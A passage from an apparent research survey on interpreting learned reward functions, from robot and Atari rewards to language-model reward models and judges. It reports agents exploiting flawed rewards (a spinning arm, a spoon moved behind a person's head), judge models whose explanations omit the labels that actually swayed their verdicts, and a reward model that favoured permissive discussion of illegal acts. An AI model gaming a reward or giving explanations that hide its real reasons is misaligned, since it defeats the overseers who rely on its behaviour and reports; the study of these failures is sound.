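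The reward for setting a timer runs to about 220 lines with descriptive names. It gives 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing correct digits, and 100 for an exact match. According to a comment, the timer need not be running, so a user who wants it to start can see the problem. A less obvious flaw is that the function that reads the requested time defaults to 60 seconds if it finds no digits in the instruction. If the user asked for "half an hour", the code would reward the agent for entering one minute. Each line is easy to understand, but a reader could still easily miss the one that causes this error.

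The Hopper program is only 36 lines long, but a reader learns less from it. It refers to measurements only by number, such as `state[0]` and `state[5]`, so a reader would need the simulator's documentation to find out what they are. The comments are also unreliable. According to one, the program gives a bonus when `state[0]` is negative, as it typically is for the expert, but the code subtracts points in that case, and slightly more than for a positive value of the same size. Even the accurate comments only describe how the expert's states differ from other states, which may not be what the expert was trying to achieve.

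In these studies the researchers read the trees and programs themselves, so there is little evidence about how well other people could read them. Reward code is also hard to write for images and sound. Sapora and colleagues give the example of "navigate to the cat", since nobody can easily write a rule that recognises a cat from pixels. They suggest letting the program call a trained image detector. A reader could then check what the program rewards once the detector has found a cat, but would still have to trust the detector.

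## Inspecting reward functions that are neural networks

When a robot sees through a camera, its learned reward is usually a neural network, which a person can't read the way they could read a list of feature weights or lines of code. Researchers can still run the network on any input, so most inspection tools change the input and record how the reward changes.

### Four ways to probe a network

Gradient saliency measures the marginal effect of each number in the network's input on the reward. When the input is an image, pixels with large derivatives appear as bright spots on the saliency map. As with named features, derivatives can miss the effect of larger changes. For example, changing one pixel of a ball may hardly affect the reward, even if moving the whole ball would change it greatly.

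An occlusion map tests larger areas. A program blurs one patch of the image, runs the network again and records how much the reward changes, then repeats this across the image to build a heat map. Blurring hides an object's exact position and, when the input contains several frames, its direction of movement. If the map is bright over a ball, the reward depends on the ball's position or movement, but the map does not show how.

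Researchers can also test a specific hypothesis by making up a counterfactual input, such as the same scene without the ball, and comparing the network's output with what they expected. A related method compares two short trajectories that start from the same state and then diverge.

| Tool | What it takes in | What it returns | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | The network and one input | A sensitivity for each input value | The effect of large changes |
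| Occlusion map | The network and one image or stack of frames | A heat map of important regions | How the network uses those regions |
| Counterfactual input | The network and an altered input | A reward to compare with a prediction | Faults nobody thought to test for |
| Contrasting trajectories | The network, a policy, a recorded trajectory and a simulator | Two trajectories with their average rewards | Which difference between them mattered |

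Michaud and colleagues, who applied the first three tools to learned rewards, recommend using saliency to form hypotheses and counterfactual inputs to test them. They also tried more elaborate attribution methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, but found they performed poorly.

### A reward for the absence of a goal

The researchers made the task easier by training each network to predict the true reward directly from an expert agent's recorded moves, rather than from human choices, which are noisy. Some of the networks still learned rules that the researchers did not expect.

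In the first environment, an agent walks across a small grid to a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent earns 1 point when it covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The network receives two greyscale images of 11 by 11 pixels, one from before each move and one from after. The environment's code finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent covers it in the second. But the saliency maps showed that the network was sensitive mainly to the second image, so it could not be following the same procedure.

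An agent that reaches the goal also hides it from view. Michaud and colleagues therefore guessed that the network's rule was to output 0 if a goal was visible in the second image and 1 if not. They tested this with three hand-made moves:

| Situation after the move | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Agent on one of two goals | 1 | Close to 0 |
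| Many goals, one of them reached | 1 | Negative |

All three results fit a reward that falls as more goals become visible. The researchers then used the learned reward to train agents in a new environment that always had goals in both corners. Its outputs were wrong almost everywhere, at about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Yet the agents earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward. Covering a goal still raised the output, so going to a goal was still the best action.

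A different change would have broken the reward. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. An agent maximizing the learned reward would go straight to this object and then earn nothing under the true reward.

### The score display in Seaquest

The researchers next trained reward networks for two Atari games, using stacks of four screen images. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the occlusion maps were usually brightest around the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the maps were brightest over the score display.

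The difference came from timing. Seaquest updates the displayed score when it gives the reward, so the network only had to detect a change in the display's pixels. Breakout updates its display one step later, too late to be useful. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout network's outputs stayed the same, while the Seaquest network's became very noisy.

They then trained agents for 10 million steps with and without the score on the screen. The reward networks had all learned from screens that showed the score. The table gives the returns under the true reward.

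| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Removing the score reduced the return from the learned reward by 24 percent in Seaquest and 37 percent in Breakout, although the occlusion maps had given reason to expect a much larger drop in Seaquest. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the returns have no error bars and agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the score. But the noisy Seaquest reward clearly still taught the agent something useful. Even with the score on the screen, none of the learned rewards was a good substitute for the true one.

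These results show that a large change in a reward network's output need not change the agent's behaviour. Suppose a delivery robot gets 1 point for leaving a parcel at desk A, 0.99 for desk B and 0 for desk C. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 raises those for A and B by more than 98 points each, but the robot still goes to desk A. Swapping the original rewards for A and B changes each by only 0.01, but sends the robot to desk B. Saliency and occlusion maps measure the size of the change, so they would rank the multiplication above the swap, even though only the swap affects behaviour. Potential shaping causes the same problem, since it can change every reward without changing the best policy.

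Michaud and colleagues therefore call the tools conservative, because they flag many changes that do not matter. They also warn that the tools may miss real problems and give engineers a false sense of security.

### Accurate rewards that taught bad behaviour

A learned reward can also fail in the opposite and more dangerous way: it can be right about nearly every example that researchers check and still teach an agent to do the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this in simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

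The dataset contains 324 trajectories from an expert policy with different amounts of random action mixed in. Comparing every pair using the true reward gave 52,326 labelled preferences. A small neural network learned a reward from these preferences using the Bradley-Terry model, and an agent trained on that reward for a million steps. The results are averages over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
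|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor training of the agents does not explain these results. In Reacher, the failing agent's behaviour had a return of 45.0 under the learned reward, while the behaviour of the agent trained on the true reward had a return of only 3.4 under the same learned reward. The failing agent had found behaviour that the learned reward rated highly, and the same was true in the other two tasks.

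More data helped in some tasks. Feeding's success rate rose from 5.7 percent with 780 preferences to 43.7 percent with 7,140 and 60.3 percent with the full set, but Itch Scratching's never exceeded 1.3 percent. In a fourth task, making a simulated cheetah run, the two larger datasets produced rewards that roughly agreed with the true one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

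#### Feeding the back of the head

In Feeding, the learned reward encouraged the robot to move the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The correct reward favours a lower $|d|$, but the network had learned to favour a lower $d$. At 10 centimetres behind the mouth, $|d|$ is 10 but $d$ is −10, so the second rule gives this position a higher reward than the mouth itself. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where the two rules agree.

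Tien and colleagues computed a saliency map for every time step of the failing agent's run. The gradient for this feature kept the same sign throughout, but under a correct reward it would have changed sign as the spoon passed the mouth. A map from an ordinary feeding run would probably not have revealed the error, because the gradient has the correct sign when the spoon is in front of the face.

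#### The spinning arm

The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. The saliency map showed only a slight positive gradient for the speed of the joints, which came from a weak correlation between speed and reward in the training data. To see why it mattered so much, Tien and colleagues also plotted how widely each feature varied during the run. The change in reward from one feature is roughly

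$$\Delta R \approx \frac{\partial R}{\partial x}\,\Delta x,$$

so a small gradient can dominate if the feature changes enough. If the gradient for speed is 0.05 and the speed rises by 100, the agent gains 5 points. A gradient of 2 for a distance that can shrink by only 0.4 is worth 0.8. A reader who looked only for the brightest features could easily dismiss the speed of the joints.

The Reacher network's input included joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates, none of which directly affected the true reward. Removing all these distractor features greatly improved the agent's performance, and performance got steadily worse as the researchers left more of them in. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the network had misused a feature the reward needs, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

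In the Itch Scratching task, the network rewarded the movement of two of the robot's joints, so the agent swung the end of its arm in circles near the itch. Removing distractors, adding data and enlarging the network all failed to produce an agent that could scratch. A successful scratch depends on the tool's force, its contact with the skin and its movement since the last contact, and the network could not learn this combination. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a feature that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched.

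Leaving out features can be just as harmful. When the inputs to the Feeding reward network excluded the food, the robot trained on that reward brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in 4 percent of runs. An agent trained on the true reward, with the same inputs excluded, succeeded in 99 percent.

#### Why the usual tests missed it

The test preferences came from the same kinds of trajectories as the training preferences, and none of them included a fast-spinning arm. As an agent looks for more reward, it moves into situations that the data did not cover, where nothing has corrected the network's errors. Even EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores shaping, could mislead when Tien and colleagues calculated it on the training data. In one Feeding comparison, a reward learned from noisy preferences had a distance of 0.136 from the true reward,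 closer than the 0.165 for a reward learned from perfect preferences. On the states that the agents visited while training, the order reversed, with distances of 0.164 for the noisy preferences and 0.130 for the perfect ones.

The saliency maps explained these failures clearly, but the researchers made them from runs of agents that had already failed. To find these problems before training, someone would have had to think of testing the reward at high speeds or behind the head. The researchers also tried penalising the agent for leaving the training data, but this made performance worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too.

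### Pairs of contrasting trajectories

Wehner and colleagues tried to find informative tests automatically. In one of their examples, a car gets a reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane. The reward function could be penalising swerving or closeness to the other lane, and one cannot tell which from this comparison alone.

Each explanation consists of part of an agent's recorded trajectory, an alternative that starts from the same state, and the average reward per step for both. Because a simulator generates the alternative from real actions, it can't show something impossible, as a hand-made image can. The algorithm scores each candidate pair on six criteria:

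- The two rewards should be far apart.
- The two trajectories should otherwise be similar.
- The pair should differ from those already shown.
- It should start at a moment when the agent strongly favours some actions over others.
- The alternative should be something an agent with this reward might plausibly do, which the algorithm judges by whether it earns a high reward.
- Both trajectories should be short.

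The final score is a weighted sum of these criteria. One search method, based on the tree search used in game-playing programs, builds the alternative one action at a time. A simpler method departs from the original for three steps and then follows the agent's policy.

The researchers tested both on a grid representing a burning building, where an agent earns 10 points for each of seven people it rescues and 1 point for each step it spends using a fire extinguisher. They learned a neural-network reward from 1,000 expert trajectories and generated 800 pairs to explain it. They then trained a second network on these pairs, as a substitute for a human reader, and used it to predict the rewards of new trajectories.

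The network's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual outputs of the learned reward, so they explained at most about 36 percent of the variation. Pairs from the tree search were the most informative, and random pairs were much worse. The better pairs took longer to produce, at about 15 seconds each for the tree search, 5 seconds for the simpler method and 0.04 seconds for random pairs. Of the criteria, a large difference in reward was most closely linked to informativeness. Shortness hardly helped the network, but it might help people more because they can compare only a few things at once.

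The pairs therefore contain information about the reward, but it is unclear how much of it a person would pick up. Wehner and colleagues tested no human readers and studied only one learned reward in one environment. The stand-in network also received 46 features designed by the researchers, such as the number of people saved and the distance to the nearest one. A human viewer would have to work out which of these to look at. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) observes that counterfactual explanations in reinforcement learning have so far been applied only to simple environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

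### Finding faults that researchers planted

One way to test an inspection tool is to plant a fault and see whether the tool finds it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) did this with an image classifier. The researchers added a coloured square to the corner of some training pictures of dogs, then put the same square on test pictures of ships. As the square became more common in the training data, a larger share of the most important pixels in the attribution maps fell inside the square.

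This is encouraging, but people can easily recognise a coloured square as a mistake. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that most such analyses examine one image at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut. Networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, but clinicians generally cannot point to the features that reveal it. A map of such a scan might highlight the right region and still mean nothing to the person reading it.

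Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, deliberately introduced a fault into learned robot rewards. In their simulated tasks, a robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube's colour stayed fixed within each task. The researchers then swapped the two cubes' colours for testing, so every test scene was a counterfactual input. The table gives the share of comparisons that rewards learned from images got right.

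| Task | One task, original colours | One task, swapped | Four tasks together, swapped | Four tasks with reasons, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83.3% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 96.0% |
| Push | 100% | 61.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Place | 98.0% | 46.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5.3% | 58.7% | 98.0% |

The first two figures for Pick add up to 100 percent, as expected if the network relied on colour and ignored size. The fault is much weaker when the reward network receives the cubes' measurements directly. In that version, accuracy on Pick fell from 98 to 54 percent.

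The last column shows the researchers' remedy, in which each preference comes with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and the reward network turns the trajectory into a vector $\phi$. The method then separates out the part of $\phi$ that points in the direction of the reason,

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,$$

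and trains the network to explain the preference with this part alone. Some of the improvement has a simpler cause. The larger cube was red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two, so training on all four already made colour a less reliable guide. Reasons then raised accuracy on Pick from 53.3 to 96 percent. The researchers generated both the preferences and the reasons automatically, and real people's reasons would be less consistent.

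Swapping the colours worked as a test because the researchers knew what they had planted, but they wouldn't know in advance what to swap in a reward model that somebody else had trained.

### Finding real faults in robot reward models

Sometimes watching the videos a reward model has scored is enough to find its errors. *RoboReward* (2026) examined videos that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had scored from 1 to 5. For the task of pulling out a drawer, the model gave a 5 to a video in which the robot failed to grip the handle and left the drawer closed, and a 2 to one in which the robot opened it.

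Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a less obvious fault in Robometer, a model that scores robot videos against a written instruction. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. When the robot failed by opening the wrong drawer, a randomly chosen success had only a 54 percent chance of scoring higher than the failure, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Across all failures the figure was 85 percent, which made Robometer look reliable, but most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little.

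Training the robot on Robometer's scores raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training it on a reward based on the simulator's own record of the drawers raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, an increase that can't be distinguished from zero.

When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. Its scores depended on whether the robot opened a drawer, and little on which drawer the instruction named.

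#### Predicting the effect on behaviour

Luo and colleagues also developed a check that addresses the problem Michaud and colleagues had raised, that a change in a reward's output need not change behaviour. They start from a standard formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. The best policy makes each trajectory $\tau$ more or less likely according to

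$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the score and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. It follows that, at the start of training, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average of all the trajectories.

Before training, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall. The formula therefore predicts that both outcomes will become more common and that the remaining failures, which average about 0.18, will become less common. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common without scoring higher than successes.

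In tasks where one outcome mainly replaces another, the comparison must be between those two. For example, a robot that stacks the wrong cube usually does so instead of stacking the right one. The researchers applied the check to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward, making seven of the predictions before training, and all nine were correct. In a stacking task that the check had flagged, training on Robometer raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20 to 69 percent.

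The check needs between 120 and 512 runs of the untrained policy, compared with 5,040 for one round of training. But somebody has to label each run, and they must already have thought of "wrong object" as a kind of failure. The check would not have found Tien and colleagues' spinning arm unless the untrained policy sometimes spun and somebody had thought to count it.

#### Repairing the reward with counterfactual images

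To fix this problem, Luo and colleagues propose using counterfactual inputs during training. After each simulated run, a program returns every object that the instruction does not name to its original position, re-renders the images and gives them to Robometer. For example, the upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot pulls it out further, the new images still show it in its starting position, so the robot gets no credit for moving it. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes barely changed.

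Robots trained on the new scores improved about as much as those trained on the simulator's own record, with no clear increase in wrong-drawer failures. Re-rendering the images without moving anything back did not help, which confirms that the reset was responsible. In tests on a real robot arm, with 120 trials per reward, policies trained on the original scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of trials, compared with 10.8 percent for the repaired scores and 8.3 percent before training. Success rates were nearly the same for both rewards, at 17.5 and 18.3 percent.

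## Finding readable features in the reward models of language models

Luo and colleagues repaired Robometer's scores by moving objects back to where they had started and rendering the scene again. Text cannot be reset as cleanly. Shortening an answer to test whether a reward model favours length will probably also remove some facts or caveats, and either loss could explain a change in the score.

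Developers usually build a reward model for text from an ordinary language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a value head. The network's activity at the last token is a list of numbers $h$, and the value head uses a single set of weights $w$ to turn it into one score, $r = w\cdot h$. This score is a weighted sum, like the delivery robot's reward, but in a model with 8 billion parameters, $h$ typically has 4,096 entries, and none has a labeled meaning. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, traced how the score difference between two answers builds up across the 32 layers of a widely used reward model from the company Skywork. The difference reached half its final size only about 90 percent of the way through the layers. This result shows where in the network the preference forms, but not which qualities of an answer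 the model prefers.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

A simpler approach is to have the model explain its choice. Generative reward models write an explanation before choosing the better of two answers, and developers also use general-purpose language models as judges. Explanations from both are easy to read, but they can leave out the factors that determined the choice.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judge models on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. They attached a made-up label to each text, for example saying it was written in 2025 or in 1950, and then swapped the two labels. Nothing else changed, so any difference in how often the judge picked the first text came from the labels. The researchers also counted how often the judges' explanations mentioned the label.

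| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift in verdicts | Explanations mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | New or old | Creative | 71 points | 0% |
| GPT-4o | New or old | Factual | 30 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Creative | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual | −3 points | 46% |

Across all judges and labels, the average shift was 18 percentage points for factual answers and 23 for creative texts, but judges mentioned the labels in their explanations in only 10 and 2 percent of cases, respectively. These averages prove little on their own, because an honest judge need not mention a label that made no difference to a particular pair. Individual results are stronger evidence. Claude 3 Haiku changed its verdict on at least 71 of the 100 creative pairs when the dates were swapped, but never mentioned the dates in its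 explanations. Qwen3 made the opposite error. It often mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in its explanations, although this hardly affected its choices.

The prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, so these judges may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Even when the reason comes first, it can conflict with the verdict, as *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes in generative reward models.

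Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turn this kind of experiment into a general test. Let $X$ be the texts, $C$ an irrelevant cue such as a label, $r$ the judge's ranking and $e$ its explanation. The judge is cue-invariant if changing $C$ affects neither of the following:

$$P(r\mid X,C)=P(r\mid X),\qquad E[\phi(e)\mid X,C]=E[\phi(e)\mid X],$$

where $\phi$ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how close its wording is to the label's meaning. The second condition can fail even when the verdict stays the same. Using 1,000 summaries, some by language models and some by older software, Tapwal and colleagues found that false and meaningless labels substantially changed the judges' decisions and explanations. The judges became much more stable when they had to write notes with cited passages, and could not edit them, before giving any scores. Passing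 the test is still weak evidence of a faithful explanation. A judge that called every winner "clear and accurate" would satisfy the second condition perfectly and tell the reader nothing.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits human experts' explanations into separate points and measures what share 19 language models recovered. Even the best models recovered only about 40 percent. In one example, a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer the experts preferred. The explanation from o3 included three of the experts' four points, among them that the rejected answer broke the limit and never named the product. The explanation from o3-mini included none, and praised the winner's emoji and layout.

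Wang and colleagues then trained a generative reward model to get both the verdict and the reasons right. The share of recovered points rose from 25 to 37 percent, and accuracy on two benchmarks was 3 and 7 points higher than after training on verdicts alone. *R-Align* (2026) takes a similar approach, with reference explanations written by Gemini 3 Pro. Such training is useful because it makes the explanations resemble good ones, but it does not show that the explanation caused the verdict. To find the cause, researchers have to examine how the model computes the score.

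### Scores for named qualities

That is easier if the developers build the reward from named parts in the first place. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this with ArmoRM, which ranked first in May 2024 on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes how they built it:

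1. They took a Llama-3 8B reward model already trained on comparisons, and froze it.
2. They fitted a linear layer to data in which each answer has ratings for qualities such as honesty, verbosity and safety. The layer outputs 19 scores.
3. They trained a small gating network that reads the prompt and decides how much weight each score gets.

The reward is the weighted sum of the 19 scores. The weights depend on the prompt, so how much honesty counts relative to brevity, for example, can change from one prompt to the next. But two answers to the same prompt share the same weights, so a reader can break down the difference between their rewards just as for two of the coffee robot's plans.

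ArmoRM's readability did not reduce its accuracy at the time. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, ahead of both GPT-4 as a judge and an ordinary reward model built on Llama-3 8B. It has since fallen behind, scoring 66.5 on the newer RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's ordinary reward model of the same size.

The names of ArmoRM's 19 scores are less informative than they look. Each score is a weighted sum of thousands of unnamed numbers, so a reader who sees a low score for honesty cannot tell what in the answer lowered it. The frozen network had already learned to predict which answers people prefer, so each score may also partly measure an answer's general appeal. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, raise a related concern about this earlier training and also object that some of ArmoRM's qualities are redundant,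 that the ratings are unevenly spread across datasets, and that nobody tested the individual scores.

CB-RM is a concept bottleneck, a network that has to compute its output from a small set of named concepts. It uses ten, including correctness, safety and readability. One part of the network takes the prompt and answer and estimates a score for each concept, along with the score's uncertainty. Another part uses the prompt to set the weight of each concept score. Each training label marks which of two answers is better on one concept, such as readability.

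Collecting all ten labels for every pair would be expensive, so the algorithm requests 320 at a time and picks the ones from which it expects to learn most. The usual measure of this is the expected information gain,

$$H\big(E[p]\big) - E\big[H(p)\big],$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the second answer is more readable, $H$ is entropy (a measure of uncertainty), and the averages run over different versions of the model that fit the data so far. Suppose two such versions both predict 0.5. Their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each prediction separately, so the gain is zero. Both versions regard the pair as a toss-up, and a label would not help to choose between them. If one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, because the label will show which version is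 probably wrong.

Laguna and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Choosing labels by information gain improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than choosing them at random, but both methods predicted preferences about equally well. They did not compare CB-RM with an ordinary reward model.

The experiment cannot show that ten concepts are enough to describe what people want, because the researchers calculated the preference labels as a weighted sum of the concept labels, which GPT-4o supplied. The concepts therefore accounted for the preferences by construction. Accuracy on the concept labels measures agreement with GPT-4o, the kind of judge that Marioriyad and colleagues found to be swayed by irrelevant labels.

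Concept bottlenecks can also leak, meaning that a score carries information other than the concept it is named after. Laguna and colleagues chose Llama-2 because it predates UltraFeedback. When they tried the newer Llama-3, its activity already correlated strongly with the concepts, and extra labels barely helped. They suspect that Llama-3 saw the dataset in training, although a better language model might just represent such qualities more clearly.

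### Splitting a network's activity into sparse features

ArmoRM and CB-RM measure only qualities that people chose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its own features. It is a network that converts $h$ into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from that list. Because only a few nonzero entries describe any one text, researchers hope that each entry will represent a single recognisable concept.

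Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM around this idea:

1. They ran 50 million sequences of web text through Llama-3 and recorded the activity $x$ of its middle layer at the last token of each sentence.
2. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct these records from the features $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W(x-b))$, where TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once.
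3. They discarded the upper half of the language model, froze the part of the autoencoder that computes the features, and gave each feature a weight, so that the reward is $r = \sum_i w_i z_i$.
4. They trained these weights and the lower half of the language model on ordinary comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
5. They ran the finished model on other data, collected passages that activated each feature and asked GPT-4o to describe what the passages had in common.

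The method needs no ratings for separate qualities. The table gives overall scores on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | Readable parts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | Sparse features | 73.6 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | Stated reasons at most | 72.3 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | None | 71.8 |
| SARM-4B with a randomly initialised encoder | None | 68.4 |
| ArmoRM, Llama-3 8B | 19 rated qualities | 66.5 |
| SARM-3B | Sparse features | 64.2 |
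| SARM-2B | Sparse features | 62.5 |

SARM-4B, which keeps about half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, scored slightly higher than an ordinary reward model built on the full network. Most of its lead over Skywork's model came from questions with several equally good answers, and it did slightly worse on factuality and safety. The drop to 68.4 with a random encoder suggests that the learned features contribute something beyond extra parameters. But the main results don't include an ordinary value head on the same half of Llama-3, which would be the cleanest test of how much making the features readable affects the score. The smaller versions of SARM did much worse than the ordinary models.

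GPT-4o's labels fit some features better than others. Feature 17289, labeled as harmful actions and advice, has a negative weight, and its example passages include offers of credit card theft and advice on deleting the evidence of a hack. Feature 60427 has a positive weight and the label "ethical considerations". One of its passages warns against asking for sensitive information by email, but another is just a polite invitation to ask more questions. Someone who trusted this label could conclude that the model rewards ethics, when it is partly rewarding a stock closing line.

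Zhang and colleagues also tested the feature most closely associated with safe answers by multiplying its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, the rewards of the preferred answers to safety questions rose clearly, while the rewards of all other answers barely moved. Changing a weight can only affect answers in which the feature is active, so the result shows that this feature is selective. This is better evidence than a label written from examples, but it covers one feature out of tens of thousands, and the researchers chose it for its link with safety. Many of the others are almost never active, so they have no label.

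Another reason to check labels individually is that step 4 changed the layers that feed into the autoencoder without requiring the autoencoder to keep reconstructing their activity. A feature that stood for one concept after step 2 may therefore stand for a mixture of concepts after step 4. GPT-4o labelled the features after this training, so its labels at least describe the finished model.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of a Gemma model to recognise false claims and good corrections. They then used the classifiers' outputs to reward the model for fixing its mistakes. With the classifiers also running during use, the model produced 58 percent fewer false claims.

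### Recovering objectives from training checkpoints

Most existing reward models have no readable features built in. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, approach these from the outside, by studying what a language model learns to do when it trains on the reward. Their method, Obj-Disco, needs the reward model's scores and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the language model saved during training. It builds a short list of objectives in plain English, one at a time:

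1. **Find what is unexplained.** The algorithm takes a random pool of prompts and collects each checkpoint's answers. It compares the reward model's scores with those predicted from the objectives found so far, and keeps the prompts with the largest average error.
2. **Propose.** A language model reads how the answers to these prompts changed over training, together with the objectives already on the list, and describes the main trend. One such description might be that the answers become longer.
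3. **Select.** Another language model scores the answers from 0 to 1 on each proposed objective. The algorithm keeps the proposal that most reduces the remaining error when it joins the list.
4. **Verify.** Several judge models score the answers again from the written description alone, and their average has to be close to the original score. The objective's average score must also change predictably from one checkpoint to the next, for example by rising steadily or by rising fast and levelling off.
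5. **Repeat.** If the objective passes both checks, it joins the list. The search continues until the list has the length the user asked for.

The error in steps 1 and 3 is the root mean square of

$$R(x,y) - \mathcal{C}\big(r_1(x,y),\dots,r_n(x,y)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the $r_i$ are the scores on the objectives, and $\mathcal{C}$ is a simple function that combines them. In the simplest case, $\mathcal{C}$ is a weighted sum, and the result looks much like the feature weights of a robot. For each objective, the method also picks a few prompts whose answers illustrate the trend.

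#### What "over 90 percent" measures

Chen and colleagues report that Obj-Disco captures more than 90 percent of reward behaviour. They trained a new language model on the objectives Obj-Disco discovered, then divided the reward it earned from the original reward model by the reward earned by a language model trained directly on the original. Obj-Disco was the only method to exceed 90 percent in all eight settings. Four settings involved writing summaries for a reward that combined three known objectives, with different language models and training algorithms. The other four used trained reward models, on summaries, dialogue, general instructions and a mixture of tasks such as maths and coding.

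This ratio depends on the zero point of the reward scale, and it does not measure the share of the reward model's scores that the objectives explain. Suppose a language model earns 8 points per answer before training and 10 after training on the original reward. A model that learned nothing would still score 80 percent. Adding 10 points to every answer's score would not change which answers are better, but it would raise that figure to 18/20, or 90 percent. The comparison with other methods is therefore more informative than the percentage. One of these methods showed a language model a random sample of answers and asked for a complete list of objectives. It sometimes came close to Obj-Disco, but its results varied more.

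#### The human studies

In one study, participants saw answers chosen to illustrate an objective and had to pick that objective from four options. They were right 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 25.5 percent when the answers were chosen at random and 25 percent expected from guessing.

In another test, participants read an answer from the language model trained on the original reward and picked the most similar of four other answers. They chose the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6 percent of the time, compared with 27.1 percent for the one based on the random sample, 20.6 percent for the untrained model and 16.7 percent for a third method. The lead is statistically significant, but its size is hard to judge without knowing how often people would have picked a second answer from the original model.

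#### Unwanted incentives

Chen and colleagues also trained a language model on a public reward model designed to promote helpfulness. In a representative run, Obj-Disco found three objectives:

| Discovered objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| More specific and clearer practical advice | 0.35 |
| Longer and wordier answers | 0.27 |
| More permissive discussion of illegal or unethical acts | 0.08 |

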